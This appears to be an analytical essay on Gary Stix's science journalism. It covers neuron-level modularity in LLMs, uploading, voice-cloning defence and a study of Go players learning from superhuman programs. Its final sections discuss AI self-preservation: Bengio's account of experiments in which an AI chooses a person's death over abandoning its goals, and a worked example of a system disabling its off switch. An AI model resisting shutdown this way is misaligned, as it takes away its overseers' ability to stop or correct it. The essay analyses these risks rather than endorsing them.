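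The clearest support so far comes from her own group. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, gave six LLMs 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem came with a near-twin that has a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The team scored every neuron by

score = (activation on the problem − activation on its twin) × effect on the answer

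where the last term is how much a small rise in the neuron's activity favours the right answer. A neuron with activations of 2.0 and 1.5 and an effect of 0.4 scores 0.2. The researchers listed the top 0.1 percent of neurons for each task and compared the lists.

Two tasks from the same domain overlapped by 12.9 percent on average, and two from different domains by 3.0 percent. Overlap is the number of shared neurons divided by the number of distinct neurons across both lists, so for two lists of 100, 12.9 percent is roughly 23 shared neurons and 3.0 percent is about six. Random lists would overlap by only about 0.05 percent, so the domains are far from separate.

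The team then disrupted the top neurons for one task and measured how much accuracy fell on others. It fell by 25.9 percent on tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 percent elsewhere. Language neurons were the most specialized, since disrupting them lowered accuracy by 20.4 percent on language tasks and by less than 0.5 percent on other tasks. The models could still mostly reason afterwards but made grammatical mistakes, which looks a little like aphasia. GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, had only the broad division between language and everything else.

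Kisako and colleagues found much the same for arithmetic in five smaller models. A model used similar circuits to solve "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three", but a different circuit when it only had to spell the expression out, so the circuit depended more on the task than on the symbols. Arithmetic circuits were also largely separate from grammar circuits, even when both tasks involved working out a similar structure.

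These results help Fedorenko, because a network trained on language can evidently contain a good deal besides a language system. They also make her thesis harder to refute, since weak models seemed to confirm it in 2024 and strong ones now do too. A model that reasons well with the same neurons it uses for grammar would count against it, and Han and colleagues could have found one but didn't. Fedorenko has also narrowed her comparison, telling Quanta Magazine that the language network resembles "early LLMs". AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) likewise concluded in *From Language to Cognition* that formal competence is the better model of that network.

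Engineers can also build this division into a model. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026) split the layers of a trained LLM into four expert modules based on brain networks, then trained the model further. It matched or beat comparable models on reasoning tests. Localizers borrowed from neuroscience identified the language and logic modules but not the social one, perhaps because the test set was too small.

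None of this settles how reasoning models think. Han and Kisako and their colleagues scored only the next piece of text, but a reasoning model may write pages before it answers. Everything it writes becomes input for the next step, which Lupyan and colleagues compare to inner speech. If they are right, these models use language to think in a way that adults with aphasia don't need to. But much of what a model writes on the way to a proof is algebra or code, which Fedorenko counts as symbolic but not linguistic. One test would be to disable a reasoning model's language neurons halfway through a long proof and see whether it can still finish.

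## What the pieces say about the risks of advanced AI

Stix wrote little about the dangers of AI, and mostly in passing. He didn't ask Fedorenko about them, and no other Q&A in Scientific American's lists of his work appears to be about them. He interviewed William Gibson, author of the cyberpunk novel *Neuromancer*, in about 2011, but the subject was cities. The magazine did publish a Q&A on AI risk, *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, but the columnist David Pogue conducted it. Stix's own pieces contain doubts that machines will soon match or absorb human minds, an article about voice cloning, and a few sentences on machines that might surpass people.

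### Doubts about smart machines and uploaded minds

The earliest of these pieces is Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*, Stix's report on a one-day conference at Carnegie Mellon University. He gives the date as October 19, and his references to the new millennium place it in 2000. The university asked the speakers whether computers would help or hinder building a good world by 2050. Most assumed that machines would equal or surpass human reasoning by then. They disagreed mainly about whether the machines would "do our bidding or destroy us instead". This is the closest Stix comes to discussing extinction in these pieces, but he was describing other people's debate.

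Stix complained that nobody considered whether intelligent machines might not arrive. Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who spoke at the conference, had predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work by 1985. Stix joked that a student could probably still earn a doctorate by designing a robot to load a dishwasher, with the examiners counting the broken goblets.

Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned about dangerous technology and wanted checks on its development and spread. He said nobody would want everyone to have a nuclear weapon in the garage. Raj Reddy, who founded Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, doubted that society would spend billions on robots that exceed human abilities. David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, said a computer would never think until someone got it to hallucinate, meaning that thought needs emotions and dreams as well as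 logic. Simon said the villain is more often a human being than a computer.

Reddy was wrong about the money. Gelernter's condition has been met only in the sense that "hallucination" is now the usual word for a chatbot's invented facts. Stix's doubts are also out of date. He noted that computers still could not answer a range of questions in "perfect idiomatic English", as HAL does in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but LLMs now do that routinely. The inventor Ray Kurzweil told the same audience that machines would be as intelligent as a human by 2030, which no longer sounds extravagant.

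Stix had better grounds for doubting Kurzweil's other promise, that people will live on as digital copies. In *Jacking into the Brain*, a November 2008 feature in Scientific American, he called the transfer of a self to a machine "nothing more than a prop for fiction writers". One obstacle was that nobody knew how neurons encode information. Besides the rate and timing of pulses, the code might involve shifting patterns across many cells. Most of the feature is about the reverse task of putting information into a brain, which was hard for the same reason. John Donoghue, a neuroscientist at Brown University, said that storing a book in the brain would involve so many cells, spread so widely, that nobody could address them all.

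Even a perfect map of the brain would leave a philosophical problem. The Dish's *Uploading The Brain To Become Immortal* (2011) highlighted the passage in Stix's review of *Connectome* where he asks whether "you are your connectome", meaning whether a record of every connection and firing pattern in your brain would be you. When Stix rejected uploading again in the 2025 podcast, he added that "we really don't know how to do that". This is easier to defend than the claim that uploading is impossible, because something can be possible even if no one knows how to do it.

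He was just as cautious about consciousness. He told Scientific American's podcast that understanding it will probably take "generations and generations", because it has to emerge from so many interacting connections. He mentioned a bet in which the neuroscientist Christof Koch wagered against the philosopher David Chalmers that neuroscience would find a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years. Koch conceded in June 2023 and paid up in wine, as Stix reported in his round-up for Scientific American, and promised to look again in another 25 years. The lost bet shows that Koch was too hopeful, but not how many generations the problem will take. Stix said nothing in the podcast about whether AI is dangerous.

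### A tool against voice cloning

Stix's most practical piece on risk is *How To Keep AI From Stealing the Sound of Your Voice*, published in Scientific American in December 2023. It describes AntiFake, a tool by Ning Zhang, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, and his doctoral student Zhiyuan Yu. It is a news article, not an interview. Zhang's quotations come from a conference talk in Copenhagen, and Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, comments as an outsider. According to Scientific American, Stix shares the byline with Silke Hahn, an editor at its German sister magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*. The article appeared there first, so it is hard to tell how much of it Stix wrote.

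Software can clone a voice from a few seconds of recorded speech. It first turns the recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes how the speaker sounds. Science News Explores' *A new tool could guard against deepfake voice scams* likens the embedding to an address on a map. AntiFake slightly distorts a recording before its owner releases it, so that the software computes an address in the wrong part of the map and the clone sounds like somebody else. AntiFake uses for defence the same technique that produces altered images to fool convolutional networks.

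Zhang's lab tested the tool against five speech synthesizers and reported that it protected recordings 95 percent of the time, even against commercial products it was not designed for. The team also tested its usability with 24 people, too few to represent the public. Zhang said a protected recording still "sounds right to human listeners", but Science News Explores reports that people can hear background noise in it. Yu explained that subtler noise would work if the defender knew which synthesizer a criminal would use, but defenders don't know this in practice.

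Zhao expected attacks to become harder and therefore rarer, but did not expect complete protection. This seems right, and the 95 percent figure applies only to the synthesizers of 2023. McKelvey School of Engineering's *Defending your voice against deepfakes* says the engineering details may have to change for the approach to keep working. At the time, AntiFake handled only short recordings and required programming skills. It can't protect recordings already in circulation, and the article says that anyone who leaves voice messages has already supplied enough material for a clone.

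### Machines that surpass people

In the 2023 round-up, Stix mentioned the prospect of machines that might, sooner than expected, "leave the human brain in the dust". He didn't discuss what such machines might do to people. He gave what he called the most benevolent answer, that humans and machines need not be "cutthroat competitors", citing the game of Go as an example.

The study he had in mind is by Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*. They analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. For each one, a superhuman program called KataGo chose its own best move and estimated the chance of winning after either choice. The researchers scored the human move by

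quality = 100 − (win rate after the program's move − win rate after the human's move)

If the program's move gives a 55 percent chance of winning and the player's gives 52 percent, the player scores 97. The researchers also identified the first move in each game that created a sequence not previously played in the records. The earlier that move came, the more novel they considered the game.

Quality had changed little in 66 years. It then rose sharply after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and other superhuman programs followed, and players began leaving the known sequences earlier. Other moves improved by about 0.60 points on average. The moves that broke new ground improved by

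0.598 + 0.515 = 1.113 points

Before 2016, these novel moves were 0.608 points worse than the others. Afterwards they were only 0.093 points worse, so novelty in itself was still a disadvantage on average, but a very small one.

Stix attributed the improvement to players adopting the program's moves, but Shin and colleagues found that copying could not fully explain it. About 40 percent of human moves matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining moves had also improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although 99 percent of openings are new to the records by move 21, so players could not have memorized the replies. The players seem to have learned something general about the game, which makes this a better example than Stix's summary suggests.

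The study can't prove that the programs caused the improvement, since it has no comparison group of players without access to them. The researchers also left open whether novelty raised quality, despite the paper's title. KataGo's ratings may also be biased towards the style that players picked up from programs like it. Still, a sudden rise after 66 flat years is hard to explain in another way.

The Go example is only a limited answer to fears about superhuman machines. A Go program has no goals beyond the game, and its opponents can switch it off. The study shows that people can learn from a machine that beats them, but it gives no evidence about whether they could control one that acts in the world.

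### Bengio's change of mind

In June 2016, Stix recommended an article on deep learning by Yoshua Bengio. A few months earlier, in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, an interview for MIT Technology Review, Knight (2016) had asked Bengio whether researchers might accidentally unleash something they couldn't control. Bengio thought people were grossly overestimating the progress so far. "Really, our machines are dumb," he said. He explained that they learned slowly, from millions of examples, improved only in very specialized ways, and didn't reprogram themselves.

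He named two large gaps. Unlike humans and animals, machines depended on people to label their training data. Machines also could not read a paragraph and then sensibly answer any question about it. He thought more attention to neuroscience could help. He wanted people to discuss the consequences of AI, but his more immediate worries were military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs.

These reasons for thinking the danger was distant depended on what machines could do in 2016. LLMs have since closed much of both gaps. They learn mainly by predicting text, which doesn't require labeled data, and they can answer questions about a paragraph.

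By October 2025 Bengio was warning of extinction in an interview with the Wall Street Journal, which *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported. He said that machines much smarter than people, with "preservation goals" of their own, would amount to a competitor to humanity. He cited recent experiments in which an AI forced to choose between abandoning its assigned goals and causing a person's death might choose the death. Because the experiments forced that choice, they show that a model can behave this way but not how often it would in ordinary use. Bengio also expected that major risks could begin in five to ten years, which is less definite than a forecast of extinction by then.

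He added that even a 1 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of everyone dying amounts to

0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million expected deaths

before counting any future generations. This is a strong reason to take a small risk seriously, but the 1 percent is an illustration and not an estimate. Somebody who thinks the true chance is one in a billion could accept the arithmetic and remain unworried.

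### Whether a dangerous machine needs a mind

The main arguments that advanced AI is dangerous don't require a machine to resemble a brain or feel anything, so Stix's doubts about uploading and consciousness are not reassuring. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" purely by ability, as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. This argument applies equally to a machine with no experiences. Koch, who lost the bet about consciousness, discussed it in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*.

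Existing systems also show that AI can be capable without being much like a brain. Despite the differences Cobb points to, deep learning is solving scientific problems that people had failed to solve for decades, as Quanta Magazine notes.

Ability alone isn't enough for a takeover, though. The best sceptical reply came in 2019, when the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that AI never had to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate others. They are right that intelligence and ambition are different things, and that people tend to imagine machines with human drives.

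But a machine could resist its operators without any instinct. Suppose a system has a 90 percent chance of finishing its task if it stays on, and a 20 percent chance that someone switches it off first. Its chance of success is

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

If the system can disable the switch, its chance of success rises to 0.9. A system that ranks plans only by that chance will prefer to disable the switch, whatever the task is. This fits Bengio's remark about the experiments, because by an AI's "preservation" he meant preserving the goals it was given. The example shows that the lack of an evolutionary past is not a sufficient safeguard, but not that disaster is inevitable, because designers can try to make a system value obedience too. LLMs could also pick up human habits of persuasion and manipulation by learning from what people have written.

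A machine could even be more dangerous if it is unlike a brain, because it might lack the sympathy that evolution gave people along with a wish to dominate. An uploaded human would presumably have both.

To address the risk from AI systems' goals, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit with $30 million in funding, in June 2025. It plans to build a "non-agentic" AI, one that does not pursue aims in the world, and use it to help keep other companies' systems safe. Such an AI would have no reason to stop people from switching it off, though someone with harmful aims might still use it.
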